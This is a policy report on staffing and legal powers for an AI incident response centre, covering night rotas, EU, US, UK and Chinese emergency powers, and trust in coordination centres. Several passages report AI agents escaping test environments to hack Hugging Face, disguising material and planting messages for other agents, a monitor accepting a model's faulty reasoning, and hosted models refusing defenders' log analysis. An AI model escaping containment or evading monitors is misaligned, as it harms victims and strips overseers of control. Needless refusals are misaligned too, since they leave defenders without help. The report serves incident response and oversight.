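The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies heavily on standby staff. Its *From Preparedness to Resilience* describes an emergency centre with 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby. The centre runs day and night but becomes fully operational only when a report meets set criteria. An earthquake struck Japan at 07:10 UTC on 1 January 2024. Just over an hour later, the centre's emergency response manager received a message that six nuclear plants might be affected. At midday Japan confirmed that all its plants were operating normally, and the centre passed this on to other countries. One attentive manager with a good messaging system could handle most of that work.

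A rota across time zones removes night shifts. In winter, staff in London, San Francisco and Singapore could each work from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. local time and cover the whole day between them. This takes as many working hours as a single site, and somebody still has to work weekends. If outgoing and incoming staff overlap for half an hour at each of the three daily handovers, each desk needs about 0.3 of an extra full-time staff member.

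Access to models and records is a more serious problem. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from certain frontier models before the UK AI Security Institute resumed testing in the autumn. A London shift without that access could take calls but could not investigate much.

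The best choice for most centres is probably two people on watch with specialists on call. With two people, one can ring the developer while the other examines the evidence. One specialist would need to be on call in each of four fields: model behaviour, security forensics, biology and law. If each specialist is on call one week in five, that takes 20 people, but they can have other jobs at the centre, a university or a safety institute.

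Britain already has the institutions for such an arrangement. In October 2026 its AI minister announced that the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the responsible ministry would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Muncaster reports that many details are still undecided. Night cover should be one of the first to be settled.

### How the nuclear regulator ran short

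The NRC's rota was sound in principle. Officers at its centre work 12-hour shifts, seven days on and seven off, and spend six weeks of each 60-week cycle in the office, where they can fill gaps in the rota. From the 2017 financial year, managers cut the centre's budget to 11 posts. They reasoned that regional staff could help if the centre ran short, but did not consult the regions.

Then retirements and promotions reduced the roster by a quarter, and hiring freezes delayed replacements. For 12 weeks there were only nine officers. At 1,420 hours each, nine people cover about 73% of the hours two posts require.

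The remaining officers each worked between 40 and 172 hours of overtime during the year. In seven of the two-week pay periods, at least one of them worked nine to 11 shifts instead of seven. Regional staff, who were not used to shift work, filled another 73 shifts, mostly at short notice. Even so, on 14 shifts the second person was not qualified. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO* points out that the NRC's own directive requires two qualified people.

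One fully qualified officer was always on duty, and the centre handled everything that came in. But some staff told the inspectors they were glad no emergency had fully tested the centre on those shifts. Training also suffered, with officers taking more than 670 hours of professional development in the first half of the year and only 28 in the second.

The officers had largely run the rota themselves, so many of their managers did not understand how it worked. An AI centre could easily make the same mistake, because a night watch looks wasteful in quiet months. The centre should set a minimum number of qualified staff that managers cannot cut without a plan for covering the shifts, and start recruiting before people leave. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), a proposed addition to the annual US defence bill, would require the Pentagon's AI preparedness office to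 report each year on posts filled, staff turnover and how its pay compares with industry. A response centre could publish the same figures so that outsiders would notice a shortage early.

### Scarce skills and pay

Watch officers need to be calm, write clearly and know whom to call. A centre can train people for that, as CERT/CC did with early staff who had no background in security. Forensic specialists are in demand, but a national cyber centre already employs some. Biologists are easier to find than AI researchers, although few know both pathogens and language models. The centre also needs a lawyer who can decide at night whether staff may send a victim's records to a developer.

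Experts in model behaviour are the hardest to hire, because most work for the developers. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, compares pay at AI companies with federal pay. In 2025 the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 and the scale for senior executives at $250,600, while median pay for software engineers at AI companies was more than $500,000. Recruits to government may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

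The pay gap is a smaller problem for a response centre than it looks, because the centre needs only a few such people. Raising five specialists from the federal limit to $500,000 each would cost about $1.5 million a year. The main obstacle is the legal limit on salaries, which the government's personnel office can waive for critical posts. Some experts would also accept less. Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Short terms suit specialists better than watch officers, though, because a centre that replaced half its watch every year would always be training new staff.

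### Extra staff in an emergency

A large incident may need dozens of people for weeks. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach, it drew on staff from across the company and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. breached.company (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked on site unpaid. Outside experts will evidently help when asked, but a centre cannot rely on volunteers being available.

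Salvador and colleagues propose a part-time reserve whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Universities and federally funded research centres can already lend staff to agencies. Harrigan's amendment would place Pentagon staff at AI companies for at least 90 days. That would help responders keep their knowledge current and meet the engineers they might later have to call. Placements in either direction create conflicts of interest, so a seconded employee should not work on a case involving their own company.

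A reserve has to be much larger than the team it supplies. If each member has a one-in-three chance of being free when the centre calls, the centre needs 22 people on its list to have a 90% chance of getting at least five. This assumes members are busy for unrelated reasons, but a serious AI incident would keep many of them busy at once, because their employers would need them too. The list should therefore include people from several developers and many from outside the industry.

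A centre must complete security checks on staff before it needs them. Some of the NRC's new officers could do the work but lacked the clearance to be in the operations room without an escort, so managers could not put two of them on the same shift. An AI expert who joined a reserve during an emergency might similarly lack the clearance to see a developer's unredacted records.

### What exercises have shown

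Cyber Storm is the largest US government cyber exercise. In April 2024 more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days responding to a fictional attack on cloud computing services that mainly targeted food and agriculture. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports that organisations in every sector struggled with single points of failure, such as an inexperienced new employee on the help desk or the absence of the one expert on a system. Some lost their main means of communication and found they had no backup on record.

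Many participants also did not know whom to contact at other organisations. Staff from cloud companies were standing by to help but received far fewer inquiries than expected. Some customers had bought cloud services through resellers and had no direct contact at the company that ran them. Victims of AI agents will often be even further removed from the developer.

Participants spent too long deciding how widely they could share information, even though much of it was already public or had come from private companies. An AI centre could avoid some of this delay by agreeing beforehand that certain details, such as an attacker's internet addresses, go to every developer immediately.

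These findings come mostly from observers' notes and participants' accounts, and the scenario did not involve AI. We have less evidence about AI incidents, although CISA used its 2024 AI exercises to develop its playbook. Drawing on legal practice, Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have tested their plans for cyber attacks but few have updated them for AI.

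Cyber Storm was also planned in advance, so it could not test whether anyone would answer an unexpected call. A centre should ring each developer's emergency number without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can stop a training run. It could also rehearse the July breach, giving the watch only what Hugging Face knew at the time and leaving out one of the specialists the watch would normally call.

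### AI tools in the centre

AI tools can save responders a lot of time. They sped up Hugging Face's log analysis and decoded material the agents had disguised. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

At the start, a centre should not let an AI tool decide which reports people see. Even at 11 reports a day, the watch would get only one about every two hours and could read them all. The tool can find similar cases, translate reports and draft questions for the developer. It can also search large log files and monthly counts of near misses for patterns. If the volume grows, the tool could move a report up the queue, but only a person should be able to move one down or close it.

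The triage model may also be the model under investigation, or closely related to it. A triage model from the same developer may share the faults that caused the incident, or accept the other model's mistaken reasoning, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. Evidence sent to a hosted model also goes to the company under investigation, unless the centre has arranged otherwise. If the developer withdraws the model to contain the incident, the centre loses its triage tool during the emergency.

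Hosted models may also refuse the work. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Claude Opus and Fable blocked Hugging Face's attack records. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run on their own machines. A centre should have at least two such models, from different developers, and use one with no connection to the case. If the two models disagree about an important record, a person should read the original.

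An AI agent writes some of the text in the records of its activity, and a message it meant for other agents could also steer the model analysing those records. The analysis model should run without internet access and without permission to change files or contact anyone, so that the worst it can do is give a wrong answer.

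## Legal powers to demand information and restrict a model

Even a centre that is well staffed at night may call a developer on a Friday evening and be told that the developer's lawyers want to wait until Monday. CERT/CC could operate without legal powers in 1988, but an AI centre often has only one company to call, so it matters whether anyone can compel that company to act.

### Four powers

A law can give officials four kinds of power over a developer, together or separately. The table shows how each might have helped after Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July 2026.

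| Power | Possible use in July 2026 | Harm from using it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Make every developer search its logs for the attack | Wastes engineers' time and spreads secrets |
| Inspect or test | Check how the agents reached the internet | Gives more people access to a dangerous model |
| Order a fix | Cut the test machines off from outside networks | Ties up staff on the wrong problem |
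| Restrict or withdraw | Halt every run of the research model | Cuts off users or stops useful work |

The more harm an order could do, the more evidence officials should need before issuing it. Hugging Face's notice was ample reason to make developers search their logs, because a fruitless search takes a few engineers some hours. It would have been a poor reason to withdraw a model, since nobody outside OpenAI knew which model was responsible.

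### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to use all four powers, backed by fines, on developers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as the end of a grace period. The Commission's AI Office carries out most of this work.

*Article 91*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the AI Act, sets out the Commission's power to request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The Commission sets the deadline and doesn't have to hold a hearing first. But the purpose of the request must be to check compliance, which doesn't include finding an unknown attacker. The Commission could probably get round this limit by asking each developer whether it had monitored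 its agents properly that week.

The European Commission's *Article 92* covers testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, if the developer's documents don't show whether it complies or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. An emergency would usually count as a systemic risk, so the office would not have to request documents first.

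*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission to request access to source code, weights, the machines that host the model and anything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging that would reveal what the investigators are looking at. This protects a planned test from interference, but responders trying to preserve evidence should be wary of switching off any logs.

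The Commission may appoint outside experts and can draw them from a standing list without a new selection procedure. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. METR, which has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate its incidents, might therefore have trouble qualifying for an Anthropic case. The Commission does not have to appoint anyone, and GovAI criticises the EU's reporting rules for not requiring an independent investigation.

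The European Commission's *Article 93* sets a stricter condition for fixing a model than for withdrawing it, which is the wrong way round for an emergency. The Commission may request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". To restrict, withdraw or recall a model, it need only meet the general requirement that the step be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could take a model off the market sooner than it could make the developer add a filter. It may avoid this by opening a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer its own fixes and the Commission can make them binding.

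Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, misleads the Commission, denies it access or ignores a requested measure. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

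Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, and most investigative steps restart that period. A developer may cooperate on the first day to avoid a fine, but the fine itself would come long after the emergency.

### How fast the EU could act

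Restricting a model ordinarily takes weeks. *Article 94* of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives developers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Under that law, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting against it. If the matter is too urgent, the authority may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

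The implementing regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date the regulation came into force. The regulation requires no notice period for an interim order, so the Commission could legally issue one within hours.

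To issue an interim order, the Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, which means evidence that looks sufficient unless someone rebuts it. It would therefore have no basis for an order against a dangerous model whose developer had broken no rule, however urgent the danger. This could happen if a researcher discovered an ability that careful tests had missed.

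Weekends also delay responses, because deadlines under the regulation start running on the next working day. If the Commission had demanded records on the evening of Friday 10 July and allowed one day, they would have been due on Monday. Two-thirds of the agents' recorded actions at Hugging Face took place over that weekend.

The office is also small. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Keeping two desks staffed at all times would take 11 of them, nearly a third, and the rest would still have to do the planned evaluations.

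A developer could also argue in court that the Commission exceeded its authority when it introduced interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention them, and the Commission added them in a regulation that was supposed to settle details of procedure. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. A challenge in the EU courts does not suspend an order unless a judge decides to suspend it, so the Commission could probably still act in time and defend its authority later.

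The more basic limitation is that much of this law concerns the market. Removing a model from sale in Europe would not stop a research model that was never for sale and is attacking people from a test machine in California. The wording on interim measures could allow other orders, such as cutting off a model's internet access, but the limits of such orders are unclear.

### The first investigations

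The Commission was slow to use these powers at first. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that by September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, asking how developers secure their models, allow outsiders to test them and monitor them after release.

In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) recounts that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

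On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing" their replies. The Commission had also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisation based in the EU.

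That was 138 days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, and the Commission still had not publicly settled whether anyone in Europe was a victim. A response centre would need to know that on the first day. The Commission might act faster in an emergency, because in this case the attacks were over and it had no agent to stop.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during tests, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

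The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include testing. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report that the Act required about an escape in May, when OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software. The Act could require that report only if it covers at least some incidents during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

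The Commission's case is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy and which produced part of the activity in the Hugging Face breach. A passage of the Act's preamble published by the Future of Life Institute supports applying the law to that model, since it keeps other AI systems within the Act's scope even when they are used for research. But most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the exemption fits that model much better.

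The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The escape hardly fits that description, even though the agents reached real companies, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data. Bloomberg's sources suggested a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then examine how well the company had judged the risk, and the escape would be evidence that it had judged badly.

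The companies can also argue that the Commission may not fine them for the break-ins, because these happened before its power to fine began on 2 August. That argument would not protect a company that gave misleading answers in October or still had inadequate safeguards in the autumn.

The exemption is too broad for a response centre's purposes. Sparing researchers routine paperwork is reasonable when nobody outside the company uses the model, but an agent that enters someone else's computer does the victim no less harm because the model is experimental. A law could exempt research from the ordinary duties and still apply the emergency powers as soon as a model affects an outside system.

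### What American law could already reach

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In an emergency, officials would have to adapt laws written for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is most useful for obtaining information. It lets the President demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act, so officials could question engineers as well as read files. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

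The Act also lets the President make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and put them ahead of other work. An official might use this power to get a developer's help in finding the software flaws that a stolen model could exploit. The Act protects companies from liability for obeying such orders, which would help a developer that had to break a promise to a customer. But this power is hard to interpret as permission to order a model switched off.

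A 1977 law gives the President emergency economic powers that can stop transactions quickly. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in large part from abroad. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, and Congress can end it sooner. The powers apply only to dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The President could use them against a foreign thief who rented American computers to run stolen weights, but they would be little use if an American company's AI agent attacked another American company. The export controls that the Commerce Department used on one frontier model in 2026 also focus on foreigners. The 1977 law exempts "informational materials", which might include weights that somebody has already published.

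A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, the judge can extend it once for the same period, and the developer can ask the court to lift it on two days' notice. The person requesting the order must have a legal claim. Federal computer crime law allows victims of hacking to sue for an injunction, but most of its offences require intent, and a developer can argue that it never intended its agent to attack anyone.

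Officials have already got a frontier model withdrawn without a law designed for that purpose. Their dispute with Anthropic over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 ended by agreement, without a ruling on whether the evidence had justified the withdrawal. Developers and officials therefore have little idea what standard the government would apply next time.

State laws grant even weaker powers. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect or stop a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws generally cannot override them, because that takes an act of Congress.

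### American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to keep risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits, assess their models continually and report serious safety incidents. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, expects Congress to keep debating the reporting thresholds, deadlines and enforcement. Audits and frameworks would give a centre better records, but developers carry out these duties before or after an emergency, and an official could not use them to halt a run.

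The bill could even leave a centre with less information. Its effect on state law is also unsettled, and if Congress overrode the California and New York laws, the reporting duties in them might disappear. A federal duty would have to be at least as broad to make up for the loss.

The "kill switch" bill announced in July goes further and would give the Department of Homeland Security an emergency power over dangerous models. Whether officials could use such a power at night depends on how much evidence they need, who can sign if the Secretary is unreachable, when the order lapses and who hears an appeal.

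If California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 became law, officials would learn of more incidents, but that alone would not enable them to stop those incidents.

Ortega proposes that the agency investigate with extensive ordinary access to the model and some access to its internal workings. Ortega thinks the internal access would speed up the investigation, but does not expect it to explain why the model acted as it did, since researchers cannot yet reliably work that out. Neither kind of access would help during the emergency itself, when the agency could only coordinate.

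### Britain and China

Britain relies mainly on consent, as no British law gives the AI Security Institute the power to demand access to a model or order its withdrawal. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions on national security grounds to operators of essential services and data centres. Ministers could act against a model by directing the data centre that hosts it, but only if the data centre is in Britain.

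Ministers can also use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a last resort. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law is inadequate or too slow, the government can make temporary regulations on almost any subject. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. People can also challenge them in court. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they would be unlikely to use it for a break-in at one company.

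China has added AI to the emergency system it uses for natural disasters and epidemics. The four phases in its AI guidelines (prevention, early warning, response and recovery) come from its general Emergency Response Law. The guidelines also sort incidents into ten categories and recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China's national CERT helped write a related framework on AI risks.

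Much of this is guidance, and Zhang and colleagues describe that framework as non-binding. The binding rules are mostly older and more general. The 2023 measures on generative AI, which introduced the registration requirement, also let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious. The cybersecurity law lets authorities restrict communications in part of the country during a major emergency if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. A company can seek review of a suspension, but the order normally stays in force during the review.

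Chinese regulators can therefore stop a public service more easily than American or British ones, but it is less clear that they are prepared for an agent that escapes during testing. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic AI emergencies remains underdeveloped.

### Emergency orders in aviation and nuclear power

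Other dangerous industries have more experience with immediate orders. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order without notice when its head believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type until their operators had inspected them. It approved a detailed inspection procedure on 24 January, and airlines began returning the aircraft to service that week.

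An emergency at an AI developer could be handled the same way. The FAA acted on a weekend, before anyone knew why the panel had failed, and limited its order to aircraft with the same part. It also made the return to flight conditional on something mechanics could check.

An earlier case shows the danger of a regulator waiting for better evidence before using its powers. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, airlines kept flying the type. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA still maintained on 12 March that it had no basis for doing so, but it grounded the aircraft on 13 March after new satellite data showed similarities between the two flights. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

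The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can likewise make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room, although nothing had gone wrong with the reactors. The first reactor restarted about two years later.

An NRC licensee can ask for a quick ruling on whether the order should stay in force while the case continues. The order stands if it rests on "adequate evidence" rather than "mere suspicion". This standard would be useful for AI because it would let officials act on incomplete evidence but not on rumour.

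The table compares these powers with those that officials might use on a model today.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act | European Commission | No limit set | EU courts |
| US emergency economic powers | Unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | President | One year, renewable | Federal courts; Congress can end the emergency |
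| US temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm, plus a legal claim | Federal judge | 14 days, renewable once | Same court, on two days' notice |
| UK emergency regulations | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Government ministers | 30 days, or seven without Parliament's approval | Courts |
| FAA emergency order | Emergency in air safety that needs immediate action | Head of the FAA | Until the FAA lifts it | Federal appeals court |
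| NRC immediate order | Danger to public health or safety, or a wilful violation | NRC | Until the plant meets the conditions | NRC hearing, then federal courts |

Aviation and nuclear regulators license every aircraft type and nuclear plant, so the FAA, for example, can name the aircraft it wants grounded. No AI authority has this advantage yet. An official who wanted to halt one research model would first have to find out from the developer where it was running. A power to restrict models would therefore work much better alongside a legal duty to keep a current list of them.

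### Should a response centre have these powers?

The case for legal powers is that companies tend to stop cooperating when they have the most to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but not enough. Even an honest company may wait too long to suspend a model when people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, wants the AI Office to have the political backing and technical staff to act immediately.

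Powers can also be easy to evade. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned in Soares' article that a developer may claim to have fixed the problem, or to have shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators specify measures in advance, such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Such an order would still apply if the developer switched models.

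The first argument against emergency orders is that they would rest on weak evidence. Suppose that one in 50 urgent reports warrants an order. In its first assessment, the centre correctly identifies 90% of those and wrongly recommends an order for 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, it would recommend orders for 18 of the 20 real emergencies and for 98 of the other 980. Only about 16% of its recommendations would be right, even though it would assess 90% of all reports correctly.

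These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever real emergencies are rare. A mistaken order to preserve logs does little harm, but a mistaken order to withdraw a model that hospitals use can do a great deal. Repeated mistakes would also make developers and courts less willing to take later orders seriously.

Powers to compel companies may also make them less candid. An engineer who suspects that a test has gone wrong can call a centre that only coordinates and ask for advice. If the centre can also halt the company's largest training run, the engineer will probably call a lawyer first. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice tries to limit this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. But developers send these reports to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission can fine them, so their lawyers have reason to be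 careful.

The objections are stronger against some of the four powers than others. Requiring developers to preserve evidence and search their logs does little damage when an alarm is false, and developers already expect to answer questions after an incident. A centre could reasonably have that power itself, provided that it could use it before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. Orders to withdraw a model do the most damage and are the most likely to deter callers, so someone other than the centre should issue them.

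### Leaving the order to a separate authority

American aviation already separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can compel evidence, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides what to require. The Department of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days, and the law bars the use of the board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Ortega draws on both the board and the FAA but gives their functions to a single agency, which loses much of the benefit of separating them.

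Ninety days is far too slow for an AI emergency, so a response centre would need an authority that answers the same night. The candidates have different strengths:

- A judge is independent and used to urgent applications, but may know little about AI models and needs a law that creates grounds for an order.
- A regulator such as the AI Office understands the subject, but may be investigating the same developer with a view to fining it.
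- A minister answers to the public and can call on other departments, but may favour a national champion or punish a company that has fallen out with the government.

The best arrangement is probably for a regulator's duty officer to order the restriction and a judge to hear any appeal. The centre would send the officer a short statement of what had happened, whether it was continuing, which milder steps had failed and what would justify lifting the order. If the evidence was adequate, the officer could order a pause of up to 72 hours. A longer pause would need approval from a judge who had heard from the developer, and without that approval the order would lapse automatically.

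A second decision-maker can catch many mistakes. In the example above, suppose the officer is as accurate as the centre and makes independent errors. The officer would approve about 16 of the 18 justified recommendations and 10 of the 98 mistaken ones, so the share of correct orders would rise from 16% to about 62%. But nearly four of the 20 real emergencies would get no order, compared with two if the centre decided alone. The gain would shrink if the officer relied on the centre's summary, so the officer should be able to phone the developer and look at the logs.

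Separation helps candour only if the law also limits what the centre passes on. The officer needs to know which model is running, what it is doing and how to stop it, but not that an engineer admitted colleagues ignored a warning in May. A regulator that received that admission might use it to set a fine. A law could bar that use while still letting the officer act on the danger. Developers would then know that an early report could lead to a pause, but that its contents could not later add to a penalty.

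The centre and the authority should practise together, including at weekends. The FAA and the NRC can act quickly because their staff know the form of an order and who may sign it. If the authority's duty officer first meets the centre's staff during a real emergency, the developer's lawyers may well be better prepared than either of them.

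## Voluntary reporting and the loss of trust in coordination centres

Whatever its legal powers, a centre will learn of most near misses only if somebody chooses to report them. People usually report because they want something in return. A victim wants help finding the attacker, a developer wants to know whether its competitors have seen the same fault, and a researcher who has found a jailbreak wants somebody to fix it. In 1988, CERT/CC could offer little beyond this kind of help, but sites still called it.

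Reporting also carries risks. News of a break-in can frighten customers, and a description of an unrepaired fault can help attackers exploit it. If an engineer reports that a colleague ignored an alert, a plaintiff's lawyer can use the report as evidence. People therefore report when they expect the centre to keep the details confidential and don't expect to be penalised for what they tell it. They can rarely check either of these in advance, so they judge a centre by its past conduct.

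### The attack on Tor

Tor hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through a chain of relays, which are computers run by volunteers. It also supports hidden services, which are websites whose location is secret. On 30 January 2014 about 115 new relays joined the network and began identifying people who used or ran hidden services.

When a user looked up a hidden service through an attacking relay, the attackers could see the name of the service but not who was asking. The relay encoded the name in the pattern of messages it sent back. If the user had also entered Tor through an attacking relay, the attackers could decode the pattern there and match the name to the user's internet address. *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014) reports that the new relays provided about 6.4% of Tor's entry capacity. The attackers probably could not see which pages people loaded. But anyone else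 who ran a relay that received the pattern could also read it, so the attack exposed users to strangers too.

Tor's monitoring had detected the relays when they joined, but the project decided they were too small a share of the network to matter. It removed them on 4 July.

Meanwhile, researchers at CERT, part of the Software Engineering Institute, had offered the Black Hat security conference a talk on identifying Tor users. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) reports that Tor asked the researchers for details in the spring and they declined. In late June they gave a few hints, which helped Tor find the attack. Black Hat cancelled the talk on 21 July because the institute had not approved the material for release. Ed Felten, who wrote the article, pointed out that CERT existed to prevent attacks and to tell people about flaws they could fix. Its staff appeared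 to have run an attack for months and kept the details from Tor.

A drug case against Brian Farrell, who was accused of helping to run the Tor-hidden market Silk Road 2.0, later confirmed part of the story. The *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, February 2016) stated that the institute had identified Farrell's internet address during Defense Department-funded research on Tor. Police then obtained the address with a subpoena. The judge refused to order more disclosure about the method, reasoning that Tor users reveal their addresses to strangers' relays and so cannot reasonably expect them to stay private.

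In *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* (2015), the Tor Project alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. This is the most serious accusation, and it remains unproved. The FBI called it inaccurate, and the university said it received no money for complying with subpoenas. The court order does not explain how the police knew that the institute had the data.

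Schneier (2015), in *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?*, concluded that CERT/CC had "lost its credibility as an honest broker". A month later he corrected one of his grounds, acknowledging that CERT had disclosed the flaw to Tor. In the meantime, the institute's silence had made the original accusation easier to believe.

Tor fixed the flaw and formed a group to watch for suspicious relays. CERT/CC continued to operate, and researchers still brought it important flaws, including LeftoverLocals. The affair seems to have done less damage than its critics expected, at least to CERT/CC's work with software makers. Privacy researchers had more reason to avoid CERT/CC, but there is no way to count the reports they chose not to send.

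The subpoena matters more to an AI centre than the disputed payment. The people the institute identified had not reported anything to CERT/CC, but potential reporters cannot tell which part of an institution holds which records, or who else may demand them. A centre should keep its records separate from any research its host does on breaking into systems, and delete personal data once a case no longer needs it. It should also tell reporters that it will obey valid court orders, because promising more would risk another scandal.

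### Paid early access at CERT/CC

An earlier dispute was about who saw reports before the public. In 2001 CERT/CC, its host institute and an electronics trade association launched the Internet Security Alliance. Companies would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on revenue, for warnings 45 days before anyone else, according to the InternetNews article *Groups: Pay Us for a Heads-up on Security Threats*. CERT/CC normally held back its public warnings for about that long. US government agencies, which gave CERT/CC $3.5 million a year, already received detailed early warnings.

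Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* objected that the press had misdescribed the arrangement. The fees were membership dues that companies paid to the alliance, not to CERT/CC, and members had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. That distinction probably mattered little to a researcher who had reported a flaw to CERT/CC for free.

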